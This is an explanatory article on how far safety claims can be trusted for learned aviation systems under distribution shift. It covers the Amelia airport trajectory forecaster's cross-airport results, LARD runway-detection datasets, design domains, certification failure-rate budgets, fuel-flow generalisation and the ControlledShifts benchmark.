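# Learned navigation and prediction systems in aviation under unfamiliar conditions, and how far their safety claims can be trusted

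## How learned aviation systems are tested and what a safety claim says

Learned navigation and prediction systems are aviation software whose behaviour comes from example data instead of rules that engineers wrote. Some forecast where nearby aircraft will go. Others work out an aircraft's own position from a camera image, or steer it along a taxiway. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs match the examples. The model can then be very accurate on data that resemble those examples and much less accurate on data that do not. Aircraft routinely encounter conditions missing from the examples, such as a new airport, haze, low sun or freshly repainted markings. Researchers call a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use a *distribution shift*.

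Aviation authorities approve equipment based on evidence of how rarely it fails and how severe a failure would be. Machine-learning researchers mostly report average errors on test data. These averages cannot be converted directly into failure rates, because of how the tests work.

### A forecaster and a camera

A *trajectory predictor* forecasts the future positions of aircraft or vehicles from their recent positions and a map. *Amelia* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for airport surfaces. Its data are position reports from a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) feed, resampled to one position per second. The model receives ten seconds of movement for up to five aircraft or vehicles, and the part of the airport map around each. A scoring rule selects these five, giving priority to traffic that is moving quickly, waiting near a runway or approaching other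 traffic. For each one, the model returns four possible futures of up to 50 seconds, each with a probability. It returns several because an aircraft approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, and a single forecast would tend to fall between the two paths, on the grass.

The camera system locates the runway during an approach. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. A learned detector draws a rectangle around the runway. A second stage crops the image to that rectangle and finds the runway's four corners. The last stage uses ordinary geometry to compute the aircraft's position and orientation from the corners. Real approach images with accurate labels are scarce, so most of the training material is synthetic. The original dataset, *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), combines generated images with a smaller amount of hand-labelled footage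 of real landings. From several kilometres out, the runway may be fewer than ten pixels wide. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) notes that corner errors above two pixels can shift the position estimate by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path.

### Training data, test data and splits

Developers use a *training set* to fit the model's parameters, a *validation set* to guide other choices, such as when to stop training, and a *test set* only to evaluate the finished model. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) call the test set the certification set and propose that a separate team keep it, so that developers cannot tune a model against it. For their own runway detector, they used real images from 45 flights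 for training, 10 for validation and 9 for testing, and did not use images from the same landing sequence in both the training and certification sets.

That precaution matters because a purely random split can make a model look more accurate than it is. Consecutive frames of one landing are nearly identical, so a detector trained on one frame has in effect already seen the next. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore kept all images of a given runway on the same side of the split. Bougacha and colleagues went further and reserved about half of their 260 airports for testing. The Amelia work's ordinary split assigns days at random, 80% to development and 20% to testing, so the test days are new but the airports are familiar. Other Amelia experiments leave whole airports out of training, and errors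 in those experiments were generally larger.

Leaving out airports is an example of a *shifted split*, which divides the data so that the test part differs from the training part in a chosen way. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) give a general method for making such splits in *ControlledShifts*, using car-driving data. One function describes each scene, for example by a count, and a second holds out the scenes at the extreme end of that description. In one benchmark, they counted the road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the car's behaviour, held out the 15% of scenes with the most of them, and then deleted those road users from the held-out scenes. The deletion should not affect the forecast, but across five models, average position error rose by a mean of 24% from validation to test, compared with 0.4% when they split the same data at random. Some of the rise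 may come from the held-out scenes being harder in themselves, but the random split alone would not have revealed it.

A developer can also try to make unfamiliar data rare in service. Durand and colleagues recommend training on every runway where the aircraft will operate, including alternates, and call this healthy overfitting. This is sensible for a cargo airline with fixed routes, until it adds a destination. While the routes stay the same, its aircraft would seldom use a runway missing from the training data, so a test on unseen runways would have little relevance to its operations.

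Shifts also differ in what changes. Machine-learning papers use *covariate shift* for cases where haze, low sun or a different camera changes how a scene looks but not the runway itself. A change in what the scene contains, such as a new runway layout, is usually called *semantic shift*. Valentin and colleagues similarly distinguish network features that track runway edges and markings from those that track colour, haze or lighting, and argue that the output should depend mainly on the runway features.

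LARD 2.0 nearly isolates the effect of image appearance, because its five image sources render the same aircraft positions over the same runways. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane test images and poorly on all the other sources. Splits by airport are harder to interpret, because a new airport can differ in layout, terrain, textures and traffic all at once, and a rise in error can't be traced to any one of them.

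### Design domain, training distribution and model scope

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which a learned component is designed to work. For LARD 2.0 it is a cone of airspace in which the aircraft is between 280 and 6,000 metres short of the runway threshold, within 3° of the centreline and on a descent path between 1.8° and 5.2° steep. The runway must have standard threshold stripes and the weather must be good. The permitted bank angle narrows from 30° at the far end to 10° over the last 2,500 metres. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, distinguish the parameters and their ranges from the relations between parameters. A simple example of a relation is the way the bank limit depends on distance. They argue that the relations are harder to define, especially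 when they involve weather, and that every ODD remains an approximation. Designers also choose its limits. Dario and colleagues drew a narrower cone for the same task, with descent paths between 2.2° and 3.8°, and found that only 64% of the original LARD training images fell inside it.

The *training distribution* is the population of which the training data are a sample. Inputs from it are *in-distribution*, and all others are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). Unlike the limits of an operational design domain (ODD), the edge of a training distribution is not written down and has to be guessed. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a set of ordinary photographs in steps, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The step at which the photographs left the distribution is a matter of convention.

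Guérin and colleagues prefer to ask where the model is right. Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x and Ω(x) for the true answer. The *model scope* is then

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

the set of inputs on which the model is correct. For positions and boxes, which never match exactly, "correct" has to mean within a stated tolerance. The scope belongs to one particular model and changes when developers retrain it. Nobody can map it completely, since that would take the true answer for every possible input. (Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" in another sense, for an image in which the network has found too few runway features.)

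The three sets overlap but are not identical. For example, a satellite rendering of a runway on a clear day, seen from the middle of the approach cone, is inside the ODD but unlike the X-Plane detector's training data. Based on the LARD 2.0 results, the detector may well miss the runway.

Dario and colleagues brightened 2,212 test images. At the mildest setting, their detector handled 72% of them correctly, compared with 80% of the unaltered images. When the detector finds a runway in a brightened image, the input is unlike the training data but inside the model scope, so a system that rejected everything unfamiliar would discard a correct detection.

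Errors are more worrying when the detector puts its box in the wrong place on a clear synthetic image that is well inside the cone and much like thousands in the training set. Most of the errors that Dario and colleagues counted on the untouched images were on images that had passed simple checks of both flight geometry and overall appearance.

### Measuring the error

For a trajectory predictor the usual measure is *displacement error*, the distance between predicted and actual position. Let p_t be the true position at second t, q_t the predicted one and T the length of the forecast. The average and final displacement errors are

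ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖q_t − p_t‖, summed over t = 1 … T

FDE = ‖q_T − p_T‖.

When a model returns several forecasts, researchers normally score only the one that turned out closest. The Amelia work uses the best of four. At Chicago Midway, a model trained only on that airport was off by an average of 3.30 metres over 20 seconds and by 6.12 metres at the end. *ControlledShifts* uses the best of six. Adding forecasts can only reduce this error or leave it unchanged, so best-of-four and best-of-six figures are not directly comparable.

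The bigger problem is that the best forecast can only be identified in hindsight. Suppose an aircraft is approaching the hold line before a runway, and the model predicts two futures, one in which it stops and one in which it continues past the line. Whichever happens, the best-of-several error is close to zero. But a controller needs to know beforehand which will happen, and the forecasts help with that only if the probabilities attached to them are also good, which the score doesn't measure.

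Detectors need a different measure. *Intersection over union* divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area that they cover together, so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no contact. A detection counts as correct if the ratio clears a threshold, commonly 0.5; Dario and colleagues chose 0.7 because landing is safety-critical. The choice has large effects. One LARD 2.0 detector scored 0.97 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.81 at 0.75, on the same images with the same boxes. (The score is *average precision*, which combines the share of predicted boxes that are right with the share of runways found.)

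The 0.5 overlap threshold seems lenient for runways that appear small in the image. Shifting a ten-by-ten-pixel box two pixels sideways still gives an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67, which passes comfortably. The box only guides the crop, so this shift is not equivalent to a two-pixel error in locating a runway corner. But detection scores reveal little about how far off the final position will be.

### What an aviation safety claim contains

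A safety claim about aircraft equipment specifies a function, a way it can fail, how severe that failure would be, how often it may occur, and the conditions under which the claim holds. A claim about the camera system might be that, during approaches inside the stated cone in clear daylight, it will give a misleading position without warning, a hazardous failure, no more than once in ten million flight hours.

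The severity classes and their rates come from general rules for transport aeroplanes that apply to any system, learned or not. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted, non-binding way to meet the US rule. The European text, reproduced by the training firm Sofema Aviation (2024), uses the same scale of terms.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
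|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or higher crew workload | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

Under US guidance, as summarized in the encyclopedia article *AC 25.1309-1*, catastrophic failures must have a low rate, and no single fault must be able to cause one.

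Older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309*, aimed to keep serious accidents due to aircraft systems below one in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. It assumed that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each. Each rate is therefore a limit for one failure condition, and a learned component is allowed only part of it.

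Durand and colleagues apply such a budget to a runway detector. In their illustrative hazard table, they class "runway not detected" as a major failure and permit a probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. They chose both the figure and the unit themselves. This limit equals the regulatory 10⁻⁵ per flight hour only if an aircraft makes one approach every ten hours. On one-hour flights, it is ten times looser.

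An average test error leaves out most parts of a claim of this form. It does not show how many forecasts failed. A thousand forecasts with a mean error of 3 metres might all be off by 3 metres, or 990 of them might be off by 1 metre and the other ten by 201 metres. The average also does not show where the errors occurred. An error of five metres along an empty taxiway is harmless, but the same error across a holding line can hide the fact that an aircraft is entering an active runway.

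Errors per image cannot be converted into errors per flight without more information. A detector that is wrong on 20% of images may be failing on every fifth frame of every approach, in which case the tracking software can probably fill the gaps, or it may be failing throughout one approach in five. Satellite navigation or a consistency check may also catch a bad position before it does any harm. The danger to a flight can therefore be higher or lower than a component's error rate suggests.

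A test average also weights conditions by their frequency in the test set, whereas a rate per flight hour depends on how often the aircraft will meet them. Durand and colleagues therefore ask that the test set span the whole operational design domain, with rare cases weighted by how likely they are in operation. Valentin and colleagues doubt that testing would be enough even then, since a good score on a finite test set may come from a coincidental cue that fails on the next runway.

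The runway detector of Durand and colleagues shows how wide the gap can be between accuracy on validation images and a safety requirement. On validation images, it reached an average precision of 0.89 for boxes and 0.99 for corners, which is very good by the field's standards. They then sampled simulated approaches, varying the distance to the runway and the glide angle, and estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times what their hazard table permits. They had deliberately stopped the estimate early to have a shortfall to work with, so it is not a final assessment of the detector. The two figures also aren't strictly comparable, because the estimate is per camera position and the requirement is per approach. One remedy they suggest, which requires no change to the model, is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it fails less often, and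 to include that limit in the safety claim.

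## Amelia: predicting aircraft movements at airports absent from training

Amelia is a public dataset of airport traffic, released with a benchmark and a forecasting model. Its developers trained the model on some airports and tested it on others, so it provides the most direct public evidence on whether a surface-movement forecaster still works at airports absent from its training data. Results vary considerably from airport to airport, although the averages look reassuring.

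### The data and the benchmark

The raw collection holds about 9.19 terabytes of position reports from the FAA data feed described earlier, covering more than two years at 42 US airports. It is called Amelia-42 in the latest version of the paper and Amelia-48 in earlier versions. The team also mapped each airport as a graph, with points along the runways, taxiways and hold lines, where an aircraft must stop before it enters a runway. The New Orleans map has about 1,400 points and the Los Angeles map has about 10,700.

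The benchmark, Amelia-10, uses ten of these airports and 292 days of data, roughly one month from each. Los Angeles and Seattle have only parallel runways, New Orleans and Washington Reagan have only intersecting ones, and the other six have both. The team divided the traffic into 19.2 million one-minute scenes. For each scene, a model takes the first ten seconds as input and forecasts the remaining 50.

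### From a scene to four weighted forecasts

The model, Amelia-TF, uses a two-part score to choose five aircraft or vehicles from a scene of up to 15. The first part is based on each aircraft's speed, acceleration and jerk, and is higher if the aircraft is waiting close to a hold line. The second part measures how far pairs of aircraft intrude on each other's separation and how soon they could reach a point where their paths conflict. The program then picks one of the five at random and recomputes all positions relative to that aircraft's position and heading, so a right turn off a taxiway has similar coordinates in Boston and in Seattle.

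For each aircraft, Amelia-TF also receives the 100 map points nearest to it, because the team expected a model given the whole airport map to generalise poorly to other airports. However, an aircraft standing at the end of a runway may be kilometres away 50 seconds later, far outside the area these points cover. *DESCENT* (Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger, 2026) presents another model, which follows the taxiway and runway graph outwards from the aircraft and collects the segments it could reach. The paper compares several ways of choosing map segments in this model, at three airports and for the most safety-critical aircraft in each scene. The final error at 50 seconds was 141 metres with the 50 nearest segments, 92 metres with all segments within 300 metres, and 63 metres with the reachable segments. Amelia-TF was not part of this comparison, but it also selects its map by nearness.

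Amelia-TF is a *transformer*, a network that repeatedly updates its description of each item by mixing in information from other items, with learned weights that determine how much each contributes. It does this along three lines in turn: across the seconds of one aircraft's track, using only earlier seconds; across the aircraft in the scene; and from each aircraft to the points of its map patch. The output for each aircraft is a mixture of four forecasts,

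p(x) = Σ ρ_m · N(x; μ_m, Σ_m), summed over m = 1 … 4,

where μ_m is the predicted position, Σ_m the uncertainty around it and ρ_m the weight of forecast m. The four weights add up to one. Training raises the probability that the mixture gives to the path the aircraft really took, and also raises the weight of whichever forecast came closest to that path. The finished model has 89.8 million parameters.

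### Taking airports away

As a baseline, the team trained a separate model for each of ten airports and tested it on other days at the same airport. It then trained joint models on fewer and fewer airports and tested each one on all ten. The first joint model used data from all ten airports. The second used seven, leaving out Los Angeles, New Orleans and New York JFK, and the third used four, also leaving out Seattle, Washington and Anchorage. The next three dropped San Francisco, then Boston, then Newark, leaving only Chicago Midway.

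The table gives average displacement error in metres for the best of four forecasts. The last two columns are means calculated from the published figures for Los Angeles, New Orleans and JFK. These airports were the first removed from training, so of the joint models, only the ten-airport one was trained on them.

| Training data | All ten airports, 20 s | Los Angeles, New Orleans, JFK, 20 s | Same three, 50 s |
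|---|---|---|---|
| Own airport only | 6.38 | 6.22 | 21.03 |
| Ten airports | 6.34 | 5.53 | 19.68 |
| Seven | 6.28 | 6.43 | 24.06 |
| Four | 6.74 | 6.56 | 24.31 |
| Three | 6.97 | 6.76 | 25.97 |
| Two | 7.56 | 7.49 | 29.58 |
| One (Midway) | 10.52 | 10.11 | 41.10 |

When the model is trained only on Midway, the average error across the ten airports rises from 6.38 to 10.52 metres, an increase of 65%. The paper reports 39% because it divides the difference by the larger error instead of the baseline. At 50 seconds, the error rises from 22.18 to 42.44 metres, an increase of 91%, or 48% by the paper's method.

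Training on seven airports instead of ten raised the 20-second error at the three omitted airports from 5.53 to 6.43 metres, or 16%. At the other seven, error fell from 6.69 to 6.22 metres, perhaps because a model that no longer has to fit Los Angeles traffic can fit the rest a little better. The two changes roughly cancel in the average over all ten airports, so the seven-airport model's 20-second average, the lowest in the sweep, does not reveal the increase at the omitted airports.

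Even among the three airports covered by that figure, the results differ widely. JFK's error rose only slightly, from 4.56 metres with all ten airports in training to 4.66 without its own data. Los Angeles's error rose from 8.80 to 9.99, still lower than the 11.36 of the model trained on Los Angeles alone. For a busy airport with long, fast movements, training on seven months of other airports' traffic seems to have worked better than training on one month of its own.

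The seven-airport model transfers badly to New Orleans. Its error over 50 seconds is 19.87 metres, double the 9.89 metres of the airport's own model, and its error at the end of the forecast is 54.56 metres rather than 25.68. This happens even though New Orleans has the simplest map of the ten airports and the least traffic, which might have suggested it would be the easiest to transfer to. Training on an airport with a similar layout did not help either. Washington, the only other airport with only intersecting runways, is among the seven training airports but not the four, yet the four-airport model did slightly better at New Orleans (17.93 metres). Nothing in the published descriptions of the airports would have led a developer to expect such a poor result there.

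The biggest gain in the sweep comes from adding a second training airport. Adding Newark to Midway cuts the average 20-second error from 11.02 to 8.17 metres across the eight airports absent from both training sets. Going from four training airports to seven reduces the error at Los Angeles, New Orleans and JFK by only 0.13 metres, which suggests that a developer could not count on a few more airports of the same kind to close the remaining gap.

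### How far the held-out airports differ

Training on seven airports instead of one adds variety, but it also increases the data from about one month to about seven. The benchmark does not separate these effects by training on the same number of scenes from one, two or seven airports. It also tests only one set of airports for each training-set size, and Midway may simply be an unlucky choice as the sole training airport. Prutsch and colleagues calculate that aircraft there cover about 430 metres on average in 50 seconds, compared with more than 700 at Anchorage and Los Angeles, so a model trained only on Midway would have had few long movements to learn from.

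That difference in scale also complicates comparisons between airports. A ten-metre error is a smaller share of the distance travelled at Los Angeles than at Midway, so the fair comparison is between models trained on different data and tested at the same airport.

Apart from the new airport layouts, the test conditions stay close to the training conditions. The team picked the test days at random within each airport's month, so a test day may fall between two training days, with the same airline schedule, the same closed taxiways and much the same weather. The test therefore covers new days but not a new season for airports in the training set, and only a single month for each airport left out of it. All ten airports are American, report through one surveillance feed and follow FAA rules on markings and procedures. An airport abroad would change several of these together, and Amelia-10 does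 not measure how that would affect prediction accuracy.

Prutsch and colleagues reran the published single-airport models with the current official code, which the Amelia team has revised several times. Across the eight airports with available weights, the average final error at 50 seconds hardly changed, from the published 54.7 metres to 54.9, but the errors at individual airports changed much more. JFK's rose from 41.19 to 55.32 metres, or 34%, and Anchorage's fell from 101.89 to 86.24. Leaving JFK out of training raised its error by under 5% on the same measure, which is far too small a difference to trust given the change in the rerun. New Orleans's error differed by 16% in the rerun, far too little to account for its doubling when the airport was left out of training.

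### What a controller would need from the forecast

A tower controller would want to know whether an aircraft will enter a runway, roughly when, and how likely that is, early enough to act. Average displacement error instead measures how far predicted paths are from the true ones, averaged across all the aircraft in the test.

Many of those aircraft are easy to predict. The scoring rule is meant to favour critical traffic, but its effect is mild. Compared with picking aircraft at random, it lowers the share of stationary ones from 17.3% to 14.5% and the average distance to the nearest conflict point from 87 to 80 metres. At Washington, 37% of the selected aircraft are still stationary, and one that stays where it is adds almost nothing to the average error. When Prutsch and colleagues scored Amelia-TF only on the most critical aircraft in each scene, its final error at 50 seconds averaged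 105 metres over eight airports, nearly twice the 55 metres for aircraft picked at random. Their own model did better, but its error also rose, from 38 metres on random aircraft to 67 metres on critical ones. All these airports had their own training data. A safety case would most need the error for critical aircraft at an airport absent from training, and nobody has published that figure.

Errors in metres also mean little to a controller until they are converted to seconds. At a taxi speed of 15 knots, the 55-metre final error at New Orleans is about seven seconds, compared with a little over three for the airport's own model. For an aircraft near take-off speed, the same 55 metres is less than a second. A seven-second error may not matter to someone planning departures, but it matters a good deal if a landing aircraft is about to reach the crossing.

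The best-of-four score ignores the weights Amelia-TF gives its four forecast paths, so if an unfamiliar airport made the weights less accurate but left the paths unchanged, the published transfer results would stay the same. Amelia-TF already outputs the weights, so it would be easy to check them by reporting the error of the highest-weighted forecast, or how often runway crossings given a 20% chance actually happen. The Amelia team proposes collision-risk assessment with fewer false alarms as a future use, and the weights would matter at least as much as the paths for such alerts.

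A model that scores well at new airports may still score poorly under other changes. The later ControlledShifts work examines this question with driving models.

### Accuracy that depends on local data

More recent forecasters are more accurate than Amelia-TF, but the evidence on new airports has not grown. DESCENT includes a "cross-airport evaluation" in which one model serves all ten Amelia-10 airports, but all ten were in its training data, so the evaluation does not test performance at an unseen airport. The single model's average final error was 41.8 metres, against 38.1 for separate models, a useful comparison for anyone who wants to maintain one model instead of ten.

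Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger (2026), in *ASCENT*, forecast the movements of airborne aircraft over the next two minutes around small airports, mostly without control towers. They report results from two datasets and a cross-dataset test. The cross-dataset test uses only data from Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport, so it doesn't test transfer between airports. The second dataset also covers the towered Allegheny County Airport, but for that airport the researchers trained and tested only on Allegheny data.

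In the cross-dataset test, the smaller dataset stops five kilometres from the runway and the larger one goes further. A model trained on the smaller set had an average error of 0.69 kilometres on one part of the larger set, which fell to 0.33 kilometres when the researchers removed trajectories that went beyond five kilometres. A model trained on the larger set and tested on the smaller did not have this problem. The forecaster therefore stayed accurate on different days at the same airport but did badly in airspace that its training data did not cover.

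A new airport is likely to be harder still. ASCENT encodes each aircraft's position and heading in the fixed coordinates of the recording site, and learns implicitly from them where the runway is and how traffic circles it. In one comparison, removing this information raised the average error from 0.35 to 0.52 kilometres. The same information would be wrong at any other airport, and Prutsch and colleagues acknowledge that it limits generalisation without further training. Amelia-TF's design instead gives up the wider map with the aim of better transfer to new airports.

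*Learning to Land Anywhere* (Larsen, Ruocco and colleagues, 2025) examines how much further training a model that generates synthetic landing tracks needs at a new airport. Such models produce a set of plausible landings rather than forecast one aircraft's path, and are meant for simulations at airports with few records of their own. The researchers trained models on about 19,000 landings at Zurich, then continued training with 0, 5, 20, 50 or 100% of the Dublin training data. For comparison, they trained other models from scratch on all of the Dublin data. To keep Zurich's geography out of the models, they described each flight by its direction, ground speed, altitude and elapsed time instead of its coordinates.

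One of the measures, *dynamic time warping*, lines up two tracks even if one runs ahead of the other, then adds up the distances between them; a lower total is better. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a track step by step, scored 29.1 when trained from scratch on Dublin. A version trained only on Zurich scored 118.2. After further training on 5% of the Dublin data, fewer than a thousand landings, it scored 23.2, and with all of the data it scored 15.9. On energy distance, which compares the whole set of generated tracks with the whole set of real ones, the model trained first on Zurich approached the from-scratch model but never beat it.

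The landing generator's failure without local data was much worse than any in the Amelia sweep, but the generator also receives less information. Amelia-TF receives ten seconds of real aircraft movement and part of the new airport's map. The landing generator receives only a label for the airport, and a label absent from its training data carries no information about where the runways are.

Of the four designs, the diffusion model adapted fastest when given a little local data, but it was by far the worst before adaptation, when the other three scored between 35 and 49. A developer choosing a model for airports with no data would therefore rank the designs differently from one who can first collect a few weeks of traffic.

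After adaptation, the generated tracks reproduced the common approaches to Dublin well. The rare approaches, mainly from the west, remained underrepresented in all four designs, even with the full Dublin data. The test was poorly suited to finding such gaps because Larsen and colleagues generated only 100 tracks per setting, so an approach used by one flight in a hundred would appear about once. Their scores also ignore altitude. Underrepresenting rare approaches may be tolerable in simulation studies, but anyone using the tracks to test a safety system would want the unusual arrivals most.

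### Ten airports are a small sample

*On the Generalization Properties of Deep Learning for Aircraft Fuel Flow Estimation* (Jarry, Dalmau and colleagues, 2024) shows more clearly why transfer is hard to establish, even with a huge dataset. The researchers trained one network to estimate the fuel flow of many aircraft types from the state of the flight, such as altitude and speed, and a description of the aircraft and its engines, such as wingspan and rated thrust. They trained it on 1,000 flights for each of 64 types and held back 37 other types, including whole families such as the Airbus A340 and A380.

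The average error was 0.54% on new flights by the 64 known types and 13.5% on the 37 unseen types. The researchers then added small random changes to the aircraft and engine descriptions during training so that the network could not rely on their exact values, and the error on unseen types fell to 10.3%. This probably understates the error slightly, because they compared different amounts of random change on the same 37 types they used to report the result.

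The change in error during training is more informative than the final number. Without the added noise, error on the unseen types rose and fell repeatedly, but error on validation flights by known types did not reveal the problem. A developer who watched only the ordinary validation score could not have known whether they had stopped training at a good moment or a bad one. Jarry and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained millions of flight states but only 64 different descriptions of an aircraft.

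Amelia-10 has the same structure. It contains 19.2 million scenes but only ten airports from which to judge performance at a new one, and at most nine of those are ever held out together. More months of data from the same airports would make the estimate for each one more precise but would not add any new airports. With so few airports, the result at New Orleans, one of three held out, could be a fluke or could mean that a third of new airports will behave like it.

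Unlike the airport work, the fuel study has a measure of unfamiliarity that can be calculated before testing. The researchers put all the aircraft and engine characteristics on a common scale and calculated the distance from each unseen type to the nearest type in training. Error rose with this distance, from below 5% for the types closest to the training data to about 20% for the most distant. An operator could use this relationship to decide in advance which aircraft the network should not handle. No comparable measure exists yet for airports, and the New Orleans result suggests that runway layout and traffic volume would not be enough to build one.

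All of these fuel errors are relative to BADA, a physics-based aircraft performance model maintained by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, not to fuel measured in flight. Jarry and colleagues call this a major limitation, and say that BADA's values contain much less noise than real measurements, which helps explain errors under 1%. They plan to switch to recordings from the aircraft themselves. Until then, the results show how well the network imitates BADA on an unfamiliar aircraft, and even a network that matched BADA perfectly would reproduce any errors in its fuel values for the A380.

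## ControlledShifts: whether robustness on one held-out test predicts robustness on another

Leaving out airports tests a forecaster on one kind of change. In service it will also meet unusual traffic and unfamiliar procedures, and developers would like to assume that a model that handles one change better will handle the others better too. *ControlledShifts*, which appeared in August 2026, makes it possible to check this assumption on car-driving data, with three kinds of change and five models. The paper shares authors with Amelia. Navarro and colleagues name aviation as a promising next domain, partly because researchers could also split aviation data by weather and time of day, which driving datasets seldom record.

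### Three shifts from the same scenes

The material is about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded driving. Navarro and colleagues divided them in four ways, once at random and three times by a chosen property. Their *characterization function* c gives the description c(s) of each scenario s, which can be one number or a long list, and their *splitting function* f assigns the scenario to a side:

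f(c(s)) = seen or unseen.

Models are trained and validated on the seen side, then tested on the unseen side, which holds about 15% of the scenarios. The choice of c determines how the two sides differ, and f determines how extreme the difference is. All the recordings come from one dataset, so a different sensor or labelling team can't explain a rise in error.

One of the three shifted splits, described earlier, uses c to count irrelevant road users, which are removed from the held-out scenes. In the safety-relevant split, c scores how much the surrounding traffic threatens the car's own path, and f holds out the top 15%. This split adapts SafeShift, a 2024 method by Stoler and colleagues for finding subtly risky scenes, to score each scene from one car's viewpoint. LongComp, a 2025 method also led by Stoler, describes the car's own situation and the surrounding traffic separately and holds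 out new combinations of the two. An airport equivalent might be a familiar kind of crossing and a familiar kind of queue that never occurred together in training.

The road-layout split turns each map into a graph and summarizes the graph by how heat would spread through it, which captures both local junctions and overall shape. A clustering program groups similar maps, and the split holds out the most distinct clusters. These are mostly long, straight roads with few crossings, while the complicated junctions stay in training, so the shift is from complicated roads to simple ones. A developer who trained a system at Midway and wanted to sell it to Los Angeles would worry about the opposite shift, from simple layouts to complicated ones.

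The three test sets overlap little. The background and safety-relevant sets share 1% of their combined scenarios, and each shares 9% with the road-layout set. Two random samples, each containing 15% of all scenarios, would share about 8%.

### Two scores and one worked example

Besides the usual errors, Navarro and colleagues report two scores, both of which compare a model with a reference. For an error measure m, the ratio is

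ρ = m(reference) / m(model),

so a value above one means that the model did better than the reference. They calculate ρ separately on the seen and unseen sides, take the geometric mean of the two, and average over five error measures:

r = (1/5) · Σ √(ρ_seen · ρ_unseen).

The reference for *quality* is a simple forecaster that receives only the car's own past movement, with no map or other traffic. The reference for *stability* is the same model's result on the random split. The final scores average r over the three shifts.

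On the road-layout split, Wayformer, one of the four main models, had a final displacement error of 2.72 metres on seen scenes and 2.93 on unseen ones. The simple forecaster's errors were 8.04 and 7.68 metres, or 2.96 and 2.62 times as large, and the geometric mean of those ratios is 2.78. The same calculation gives 2.48 for average displacement error, 2.48 for a version of final error that also penalizes low confidence in the best forecast, and 1.47 for the share of scenes in which every forecast missed by more than a set distance. For collision rate, the share of scenes in which a forecast passes within 0.25 metres of another road user's real path, it gives 0.91, because Wayformer's forecasts ran into other traffic more often than those of the simple forecaster, which has no information about other traffic. The average of the five is a quality score of 2.02, which on its own doesn't show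 that Wayformer did worse on collisions.

Wayformer's stability on the same split is 0.89. Its final error was already 18% higher on the seen scenes than on the random split, and it rose only another 8% from the seen to the unseen scenes. The stability score therefore reflects both how well a model learned from the altered training set and how much worse it does on the held-out scenes.

The simple forecaster scored 1.19 for stability on the road-layout split, as if the shift had improved it. Its final errors on both sides of that split were about a quarter lower than on the random split. Splitting the same 45,000 scenarios differently cannot make both sides easier at once, so the training must have gone differently, either because the selection of scenes changed or by chance. Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences to the shifts, but they trained each model only once per split,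 which doesn't show how much the results vary by chance.

### Results under the three shifts

The table gives the change in final displacement error from seen to unseen scenes. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published scores for each shift.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Background shift | Safety-relevant shift | Road-layout shift | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
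| Simple forecaster | 0.6 | +12% | +3% | −5% | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 | +27% | +21% | +37% | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 | +23% | +8% | +17% | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Wayformer | 15.1 | +21% | +11% | +8% | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| MTR (reduced version) | 27.2 | +21% | +11% | +8% | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| Mean of the five | | +21% | +11% | +13% | | |

On the random split, the mean rise was 0.6%. Collision rates rose by a mean of 26% under the safety-relevant shift, even though that shift had the smallest mean effect on final error, and fell by 22% under the background shift and 5% under the road-layout shift. They probably fell under the background shift because the deletions left fewer road users to collide with. On the held-out straight roads, there is less interaction to mispredict.

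The quality and stability rankings are nearly the reverse of each other. The simple forecaster ranks last on quality and first on stability, because it was already off by ten metres on familiar scenes and had little accuracy to lose. AutoBot ranks second on quality and last on stability, so choosing by stability would have meant rejecting the model with the fewest predicted collisions under the safety-relevant shift. Its collision rate rose by 45%, more than any other model's, but at 3.2% it was still the lowest of the five.

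Within this small group, results on one shift predicted results on another, at least for final error. The five models rank in the same order on all three held-out tests and on the ordinary random test, with Wayformer best. The percentage rises in final error are less consistent. AutoBot's is the largest under every shift, but SceneTransformer's is the second largest under two shifts and the smallest of the four main models under the third. The models rank quite differently on collision rate.

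Validation scores were less reliable predictors of error on new roads. On the road-layout split, AutoBot had a lower final error than Wayformer on the seen scenes (2.53 metres against 2.72) but a higher one on the unseen roads (3.46 against 2.93). A developer choosing between them by validation score would have picked the model with the larger error on unseen roads.

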